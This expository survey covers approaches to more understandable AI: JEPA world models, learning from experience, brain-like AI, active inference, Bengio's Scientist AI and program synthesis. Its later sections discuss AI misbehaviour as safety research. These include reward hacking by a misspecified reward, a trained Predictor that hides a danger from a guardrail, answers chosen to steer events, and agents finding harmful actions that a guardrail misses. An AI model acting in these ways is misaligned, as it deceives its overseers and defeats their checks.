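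The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first. People notice only the regularities that are simple enough for them to spot, and those may be easier to explain than whatever a trillion-weight network has picked up. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

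## Learning from the brain and from experience

ARC's plan is to try to explain whatever network comes out of training. Other researchers want to change the learner itself, so that it gets its knowledge from video, from the results of its own actions, or by a method borrowed from the brain. A better learner would understand more, but its builders might understand it no better than they understand today's models.

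### Predicting a summary instead of the picture

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that predicting raw data wastes much of a model's capacity. In a video of a car driving past a tree, a model that has to predict every pixel of the next second will make many of its errors on the leaves, whose exact movements nobody could predict. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing part of the video rather than its pixels. The summary can include the car's position and leave out the leaves.

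Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea to video on a large scale. An encoder *E* turns video into lists of numbers. A predictor *P* receives the numbers for a video *x* with some patches missing and has to guess the numbers for those patches in the full video *y*. Training minimises the difference

$$\big\| P(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\|_1$$

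where Δ marks the missing patches and the double bars add up the absolute differences.

A JEPA can meet this objective with a useless encoder. If the encoder turned every video into the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor could always output that list and its error would be zero. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse. A language model can't reduce its error this way because it has to predict words that people have already written, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

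V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse with two tricks, which appear in the formula as sg and $\bar\theta$. The first is a stop-gradient: training changes the weights that make the guess but not the weights that make the target, so it can't reduce the error by pulling the target towards the guess. The second is to make the target with a separate encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's. After each step, each of these weights might be 99.9% its old value and 0.1% the main encoder's. This works well in practice, but the formula alone doesn't rule out collapse, because an encoder that gave the same output for every input would still have zero error.

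Another approach adds a penalty when the representations of different inputs are too alike. *LeJEPA* (2025) claims that its version removes collapse by design. Its penalty pushes the representations to spread out equally in every direction, like a bell curve in many dimensions, because nobody knows in advance which direction a later task will depend on. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and a simple rule is later fitted to them from labelled examples. The less a number varies, the harder it is to estimate its effect. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1, the estimate for the second number has ten times the error variance. *LeJEPA* offers a proof that equal spread minimises the worst-case risk on later tasks, and tests the method on more than 60 network designs.

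The proof would be a small piece of the theory of training that builders lack. But *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that the trained representations don't have the intended shape, because the penalty can be small even when the representations are far from that shape. It also argues that the penalty conflicts with the other half of the objective, which pulls related views of an image together. If so, the method works for reasons other than those in its proof.

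### Robot arms and AMI Labs

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The predictor learned how each movement of the arm changes the scene. The recordings included failed attempts, and no labels marked which attempts had succeeded.

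To choose a movement, the system predicts the results of 800 candidates and compares them with a picture of the goal. It concentrates on the best candidates over ten rounds, carries out the best one and then looks again. The researchers compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate a human operator's movements. Both models controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

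| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each task had only 20 trials. The difference of one success in moving a held box is too small to mean anything, but 16 successes against 3 in placing the cup is unlikely to be luck. On these tasks, a system that predicted the effects of its movements did better than one that copied human movements.

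For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also gave the system pictures of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, so it didn't have to work out the steps itself. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The model's predictions get less accurate the further ahead they extend, which makes long plans unreliable.

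Predicting summaries made planning much faster. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video. At 18 movements per object, planning would take about five minutes instead of 72. Cosmos never successfully picked up and placed an object. A better-tuned version might do better, since the researchers believe nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before.

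Later projects have extended the method. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen encoder but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot recordings. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a complete system with only 15 million weights and reports planning up to 48 times faster than with larger models. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results so far in this area "promising yet still limited".

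LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it will start with fundamental research and shouldn't be expected to have a product within months. It plans to release code openly and has a partnership with Nabla, a digital health company. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* adds that AMI is targeting industrial uses and had no research results of its own when it raised the money. In September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

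LeCun and a colleague have since made the stronger claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (reported by Cadot, 2026, in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). Even if other researchers confirm this, it would be evidence only about the system's understanding. A JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, so people can't watch them as they could watch a video generator's. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes this as the trade-off of the approach.

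### Learning from experience alone

V-JEPA 2 copies people less directly than a language model does, but people still chose what to film, and YouTube tutorials supplied the largest share of its training samples. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want AI to depend on people much less. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data is running out as a source of progress, because it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They expect an agent that learns from the results of its actions to keep producing new data, which will get more useful as the agent improves. They imagine agents that learn over months or years, as people do, instead of in short separate conversations.

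Sutton goes further in an interview with the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, base their case on the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton calls training on artificial data a big mistake for the same reason. Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. To train it in a simulator, experts would first have to work out what to simulate, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

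Silver and Sutton argue that rewards could come from the world's many measurable signals, such as exam results, energy use and heart rate. This is their reply to the usual objection that most of life has no score, so nobody can say exactly what reward a good teacher or diplomat should get. A user could ask an agent to improve her fitness, and a second network would turn that request into a reward based on her pulse, sleep and daily steps. If she was dissatisfied with the results, her feedback would adjust the reward, so a little human judgement could guide a large amount of independent learning.

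This reply answers the claim that no reward exists, but it doesn't solve the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. A step counter strapped to a dog, for example, would record many steps even if the user hadn't walked. The user would soon notice and correct the reward, but correction is harder when she can't judge the results or when the damage is done before she complains. The reply also brings back human judgement, so it supports using that judgement sparingly more strongly than it supports doing without it.

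Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that superintelligence can come from experience and play without imitating human data. Transformer reports that he raised more than $1 billion for it in April 2026, and that it has no product and probably won't have one for some time. The main evidence for the bet is still AlphaZero, which was given the rules of its games and an exact reward.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab, which is working on how a network can learn from a single stream of experience without losing old knowledge. Ordinary training uses one step size for how far to move the weights. Oak Lab would give each weight $w_i$ its own step size $\alpha_i$:

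$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Suppose two weights each have a gradient of 2. The one with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while the one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002. The system would learn the step sizes too, so that most of the network stayed nearly still while the parts relevant to a new example changed. A second method, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights. Sutton says that ordinary networks get random variety only at the start and gradually use it up.

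The founders believe these methods can cure catastrophic forgetting, but they haven't yet shown it in a system comparable to a leading language model. Javed says that an existing model couldn't just switch to them and would have to start from scratch, and he expects the new approach to get worse results before it gets better ones. Their long-term target is a trillion-weight mind that runs on 20 watts. Sutton argues that computers double in efficiency every 18 months, or about 100-fold in ten years, so a system that runs on 2,000 watts today would reach the target in a decade. Javed concedes that with current technology, just storing a trillion weights would probably take more than 20 watts.

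V-JEPA 2 has learned a model of the world and uses it to plan the movements of a robot arm, contrary to Sutton's claim that no system in the field has learned such a model and then planned with it. Javed makes the narrower and more defensible claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as "fly to another city", which covers thousands of smaller actions. Sutton thinks that people can't specify the right abstractions in advance because they depend on the agent's world. So if Oak Lab succeeds, its builders will understand the learning rule well, but they will have deliberately left the machine to form its own concepts.

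### A learner steered by built-in drives

Sutton's earlier work has an unexpected connection to the brain. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, in which a learner updates its estimate of how good a situation is by using its estimate for the situation that follows:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

*V* is the estimate, *s* the present situation, *s′* the next one, *r* the reward and *α* the step size. Suppose a child hears an ice-cream van's bell and then gets ice cream, with a reward of 1. Let the estimates for the bell and the ice cream start at zero, and let *α* be 0.5. After the first day, the ice cream has a value of 0.5 and the bell still has none. The bell's value rises to 0.25 after the second day and 0.5 after the third, as value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever predicts it.

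Neuroscientists later found the same pattern in dopamine neurons. In monkeys, these neurons first responded to a squirt of juice. Once the monkeys learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead, and their activity dipped if the juice did not arrive.

Steven Byrnes, who argues that imitation can't produce real continual learning, uses this kind of mechanism in a broader account that divides the brain into two parts. One part, mainly the cortex, starts with little or no knowledge of the world and learns to predict sensory input. The other, which he calls the Steering Subsystem and places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that evolution built in.

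In forum comments, Byrnes explains how the two parts handle cold. Sensors in the skin and the hypothalamus detect a low temperature and send signals to both. The Steering Subsystem responds with shivering, discomfort and an urge to get warm. The cortex receives the signals as more unlabelled data to predict, and by learning to predict them it forms a concept of cold, linked to shivering, ice and whatever else tends to go with it. The built-in reactions act as rewards and punishments that teach the learner to favour some of its concepts and avoid others.

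Engineers would need to know much more than this to build such a machine. Nobody can yet describe the cortex's learning method in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, or list all the drives. Social drives are especially puzzling. The body has no sensor for a friend's disappointment as it does for cold, so the Steering Subsystem must somehow respond to a thought in a world model whose contents it can't read. The dopamine experiments support the account of reward but provide little evidence about how this happens.

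Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be more dangerous than language models. He gave most of his reasons in reply to someone who hoped to make AI safer by designing it from an understanding of intelligence, but they also apply to brain-like AI. Language models use human concepts and often write out their reasoning, which gives some protection that brain-like AI might lack. He also expects brain-like AI to need far less computing power, perhaps only a single consumer graphics card, so many people could run it and governments would struggle to control it. Because it would learn quickly from little data, it might also go from mediocre to superhuman quickly, leaving less time to find problems.

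These are predictions about a machine that doesn't exist, and the one about hardware is especially uncertain. Not everyone who wants to replace language models shares his worry. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction.

In his reply, Byrnes also challenges the hope that understanding intelligence would make AI safe. He compares it to hoping that a physicist who understood string theory would see how to build a perpetual-motion machine, which more general principles rule out. For example, builders who understood their AI's search could limit how many steps ahead it planned, but a harmful plan might take fewer steps than the plan they wanted, and the limit wouldn't block it. The comparison is too strong because, unlike perpetual motion, safe AI hasn't been proved impossible. But his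 example does show that builders can know how a planner works without knowing which plans are dangerous.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a more unified theory of the brain, in which perception, learning and action all reduce a quantity called free energy. Write *y* for what an agent observes, *z* for the hidden cause, *q*(*z*) for the agent's belief about the cause, and *p* for the probabilities in its model of the world. The free energy is

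$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(z)}{p(y,z)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) - \log_2 p(y)$$

The KL term measures how far the agent's belief is from the best one its model allows. The last term is the prediction loss that language models reduce in pretraining. Since the KL term is never negative, free energy is always at least as large as this loss.

Suppose an agent sees wet grass. In its model, the chance of rain is 50%, and the grass is wet 80% of the time after rain and 20% of the time otherwise. Wet grass then has a probability of 50%, so the loss is 1 bit. If the agent still believes the chance of rain is 50% after seeing the grass, its free energy is 1.32 bits. Updating to the correct belief, 80%, reduces it to 1 bit.

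An agent can also reduce free energy by acting to make its observations match its model's predictions. Supporters use this to describe goals. For example, an agent whose model predicts that it will be warm can make that true by moving closer to the fire. When it plans, it favours actions that should bring preferred results or teach it something. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents reducing free energy as the single objective, and as an advantage over reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from outside and a standard agent has no principled way to doubt it.

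*AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at VERSES and several universities, describes a system that plays simple video games from the pixels without a neural network. One part of it groups pixels into objects, another sorts the objects into types, a third learns typical motions such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns what happens when objects meet. If nothing the system has learned explains a new observation, it adds a new component. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components of the fourth part that no longer need to be separate.

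The researchers compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, after 10,000 steps of play in each of ten games. The table gives average total scores over ten runs. The last column is for a version of AXIOM without the bonus for actions it learns from.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the learning bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
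| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, tied with the better of them in two and lost to both in Cross and Drive, although the paper says it did at least as well in every game. Its lead was very large in Gold and Hunt. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3, but it was slower per step than BBF because its planning takes at least a quarter of a second.

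The last column shows that AXIOM's average score was higher without the learning bonus in eight of the ten games, though many of those differences are within the noise. That bonus is what most clearly separates active inference from ordinary pursuit of reward. Removing the merging of components had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. The experiment is therefore better evidence for building in assumptions about objects than for minimising free energy.

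The same team also designed the games, in which plain coloured shapes move along smooth paths, as AXIOM assumes. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the comparison. Other active-inference systems have produced more modest results. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) says that they often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard tests. Many such tests are small, and *JAXbounce* (2026) offers a Pong-like game as a harder one.

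AXIOM gives its builders more understanding than the other programmes do. They can read the position, colour and shape it has assigned to each object and plot where on the screen it predicts it will lose points. But people designed those categories. The paper says applying the approach to games like Minecraft should require a way to learn such assumptions from data, and learned ones might be harder to read.

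### Contents that nobody can read

Byrnes presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If programmers have to write in every fact, such as that tyres are black, they will never finish. If the machine learns such facts itself, it will accumulate an enormous store of statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The programmers would know exactly how the machine stores and uses these statements, but not what the entities stand for. The machine's goals would refer to those entities too, so the programmers couldn't be sure what it was trying to do.

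He points out that builders are already in this position with language models, whose code they understand but whose weights they can't read. Replacing the learner with a more efficient one might reduce a trillion unlabelled numbers to a billion, which is still far too many to read. Similarly, he says an image-recognition program with five million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names would be only slightly clearer than a network.

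The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because people can label some of what a machine has learned. Interpretability methods can work on these systems too, and a smaller or better organised store would give them less to search. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. People can therefore ask what the encoder has learned, though the answers pass through a second network that people can't read either.

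The concepts of a machine that learned without human data could be harder to label, because its training would give it no reason to divide the world up as people do. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives some reason to expect that it would share concepts like temperature, which can be inferred independently from many parts of the world. But Byrnes's example of a concept that matters for safety is the difference between advising someone and manipulating them, and nobody has shown that a machine would need this concept to predict the world well.

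## Systems that state their theories explicitly

Builders could have a machine write its knowledge down from the start, as hypotheses or programs that people can read, instead of labelling its concepts after it has learned them. The old expert systems stored knowledge this way, but people had to supply the rules. In the 1970s researchers turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules. As Transformer notes, these left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. In most of the newer research programmes, the machine has to find the rules itself.

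### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says he began his research with the hypothesis that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, could explain intelligence (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025 (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero wants to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals in it.

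In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals, and limits the machine's actions to reporting probabilities.

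The weight of a theory *T* after seeing data *D* follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)} \times P(D \mid T)$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits. As in Solomonoff's ideal predictor, each extra bit halves the starting weight. A theory 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times less probable, and must give the data 1,024 times as much probability to draw level. Suppose the shorter theory treats each result of a medical test as a coin toss, while the longer one predicts every result correctly and with certainty. Each result doubles the longer theory's relative weight, so it draws level after 10 results and is 1,024 times more probable after 20.

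The inference machine should average the theories' answers using these weights. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the right answer is 45%. Ordinary training often settles on one of several explanations that fit equally well, so it might produce a system that reports no risk.

Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their weights. If three theories had weights of 6, 3 and 1, the network should generate them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A network trained only to maximise its score could generate the best one every time. The developers then use the theories to create artificial cases and train the inference machine on them. The number of cases is limited only by computing power, so more of it should bring the machine's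 answers closer to the correct average.

More computing power can't correct a bad set of theories, because false theories generate misleading cases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an explicit world model have done best in games, where people already know the rules, and less well where the machine has to learn them. They hope that considering many theories at once will prevent the overconfidence that caused some of those failures.

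### Learning from people without copying them

A Scientist AI would still learn a great deal from human writing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how it could do so without imitating the writers. Before training, a separate process labels every item of data. It marks measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something.

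One example is a Flat Earth Society page stating that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The system would accept as fact only that the society made this claim. It would treat the claim's truth as separate and unobserved, and estimate its probability from all its other information. A user could then ask whether the Earth accelerates upward, as well as what people say about it.

In this version, a network called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor, the inference machine, estimates how probable each one is. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor's estimate for the sketch would affect its estimate for the conjecture, and a mathematician could read the sketch.

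The training also has to be what the paper calls consequence-invariant. The developers fix the data in advance and never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens when people act on its answers. The aim is to avoid training the Predictor to give answers for their effects.

The system may still predict the effects of its answers, and sometimes it has to. If publishing a probability *q* that a bank will fail frightens customers and changes the true probability to 0.1 + 0.5*q*, only *q* = 0.2 is still correct after publication. Some questions have several answers that stay correct once published, and a system free to choose among them could steer events without being wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate code with written criteria, which people can audit.

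The same code contains a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, which adds 2.3 to the log odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

### The safety theorem

Even with an honest objective, training might by chance produce a Predictor that hides a danger from the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, so that each band contains Predictors about equally far from the ideal. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share. Then at every step of training

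$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes only a few lines, because nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small.

They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

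This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the figure makes the danger look far less likely than it may be, because a network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that didn't recognise flattery as a risk could make all 10,000 errors for that reason. If one Predictor in 100 had this flaw, the share would be 1%.

The argument that *C* is small is stronger, since consequence-invariant training doesn't select for harmful effects, but it could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident. Researchers could search for them among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

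The theorem also depends on the ideal guardrail being safe over a long series of answers. If the effects added up, 50 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 would together multiply the odds of harm by nearly 150. Bengio and colleagues treat safety over the whole series as a further assumption that developers would have to check.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as showing that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That holds for the danger the theorem covers, which is a Predictor with hidden aims. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

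### What LawZero has built

LawZero's published work on Scientist AI so far consists of a design and arguments for it. LawZero's *Research* page lists three papers and no released model. One paper reports experiments, but they test whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations. The 2026 safety paper states what the data-labeling process must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The methods for generating theories have so far worked only on short theories about particular fields.

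The organisation had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, but it hasn't decided what its eventual product will be. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

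### World models with proofs

Bengio also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, which asks for stronger assurance. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Anyone can check this evidence, which might be a full proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

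For example, an AI might fill a water tank 100 centimetres deep. In its world model, the pump raises the level by at most 3 centimetres between readings and nothing else raises it. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. If the AI pumps only after a reading below 96, the level can never reach 99, provided that it starts below 99. The verifier can prove this without knowing anything else about how the AI decides when to pump. But if rain gets into the tank, the world model is wrong and the proof no longer guarantees that the tank won't overflow.

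The British research agency ARIA, which also supported Kosoy and Pathak's work, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to pursue this approach. The original plan was to develop a common mathematical language for world models and specifications, have AI help experts write them, and try the method on systems such as power grids. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to turn trained networks into provably safe code has a similar aim, but Safeguarded AI starts with a model of the surroundings that people have agreed on and doesn't need to explain the network inside the controller.

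### Programs that grow their own vocabulary

A computer can also search for a short program that explains some examples, a method called program synthesis. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 20 basic functions, there are $20^{12}$, or about four million billion, ways to choose a sequence of 12. If the computer has already solved easier problems and saved a useful combination as a 21st function, it might need a sequence of only four, which leaves $21^4$ = 194,481 possibilities.

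DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds such a library for itself in a repeating cycle:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, and a neural network suggests where to look.
2. It rewrites the successful programs to find parts they have in common, and adds a part to the library if doing so makes the library and programs shorter overall.
3. It trains the neural network on its past solutions and on new problems made by running random programs from the library.

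DreamCoder started with basic operations on lists and built a function that finds the largest number. It used that function to build another that finds the *n*th largest, which it then used to sort lists. A person can read each step. Each concept also makes later ones easier to find. Language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning, though DreamCoder showed it only on small, well-defined problems.

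François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop in 2025 to take this approach much further. They plan to use deep learning to guide the search for programs, because they expect a machine that builds programs to learn from far fewer examples than one that fits a network to data.

Other companies combine language models with symbolic methods, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Transformer reports that Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026 for a platform that proposes scientific hypotheses and designs experiments. The platform's symbolic part reflects Yuan Cao's view that people invent concepts by constantly revising a graph of those they already have.

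DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is an older but better-documented combination. A symbolic program derives everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line, and the symbolic program runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, because a line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two matching halves. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and people could check every step of its proofs.

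In 2025, Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed a research plan to find a training method that produces a standalone model of the whole world, with no agent attached and a structure that people can follow without decoding a network. He bets that the world divides into levels, such as molecules, cells and animals, and that a few well-chosen variables can describe each level well. Natural latents are one attempt to define such variables. The training method doesn't exist yet.

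### Whether the knowledge can be written compactly

The commenter who rejected Davis's hope argued that most knowledge consists of endless detail. If so, none of these systems could write down enough of it. Bengio and colleagues reply that describing how something works takes far less than answering questions about it. The nine rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, and no computer can play perfectly. The laws of physics are also short compared with the calculations needed to apply them.

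The reply is right about Go, but its discussion of physics shows the limits of its argument. Nobody has enough computing power to predict a living cell from the equations of quantum mechanics, so people also need chemistry and biology, with separate theories for different situations. A robot fetching milk needs still more information, including where the household keeps its fridge. And since the inference machine, which does most of a Scientist AI's computation, is a neural network, it could be as hard to read as today's models.

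In the later design, the Explainer generates only statements relevant to the current question, so nobody has to read a complete theory of the world. Training also penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, which should discourage fluent but irrelevant explanations. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might still encode beliefs that no statement expresses.

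The other programmes mostly deal with the problem by choosing suitable subjects. Engineers have already written down much of how a power grid behaves, and DreamCoder's tasks had short solutions. Ruthenis can't narrow his subject this way, so his plan depends more than the others on the world being as well organised as he hopes.

### Who checks the specification

A proof that a tank won't overflow is useful because everyone agrees on what overflowing means. "Don't manipulate the user" is much harder to specify, and a verifier can prove that a system meets a specification even if the specification is bad. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that people can start with narrow systems, and that a written specification at least lets others find its mistakes before anyone relies on it.

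Bengio and colleagues say that people must choose which harms Scientist AI's guardrail should prevent, and they don't try to settle the choice themselves. A definition of harm that could withstand a powerful search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think the guardrail's definition can be imperfect because nobody trains the Predictor to get around it. The Predictor can also consider several readings of an ambiguous rule and count an action as risky if it is harmful under any plausible one.

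That defence is weaker for the product LawZero plans to build first. A guardrail on another company's agent judges actions that the agent chose, and an agent under pressure to finish its task may find harmful actions that the guardrail accepts. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero, a small nonprofit, would then have to keep up with the leading laboratories.

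Program synthesis has a simpler version of the problem. The examples are the specification, and several programs may fit them all. If 2 goes in and 4 comes out, the program might double numbers or square them. A second example, in which 3 gives 6, rules out squaring but leaves many other programs. A preference for short programs usually helps, and people can read the result, but the shortest program may not be the one the user meant.

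### Who proposes the hypotheses

A language model is the obvious source of new hypotheses because it is trained on so many human explanations. Unreasonable Labs uses one, and Safeguarded AI planned to have frontier models help write its world models. Bengio and colleagues note that language models may be good at this because people write so much about causes and reasons. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail. That guardrail would be a statistical copy with a different final stage of training.

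In the long term, Bengio and colleagues plan to train the final Predictor from scratch. They rule out starting it from a pretrained language model, though they would accept one in experiments that compare the two approaches. Human writing would still supply most of the evidence, but the Predictor would learn to explain it rather than imitate it. Whether this works depends on the labelling process, which nobody has completed, and if language models do the labelling, some of their mistakes could get into the data.

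DreamCoder practised on problems it had made up, and DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's language model on about 100 million artificial examples instead of human proofs. People still supplied DreamCoder's basic functions and AlphaGeometry's rules of geometry, but these are short enough to read.

Supporters can also argue that the source of a hypothesis doesn't matter if something reliable checks it. This is a good argument in geometry, where a wrong suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't make a false proof pass. It is much weaker for Scientist AI, where the Predictor that checks the Explainer's statements is itself a trained network.
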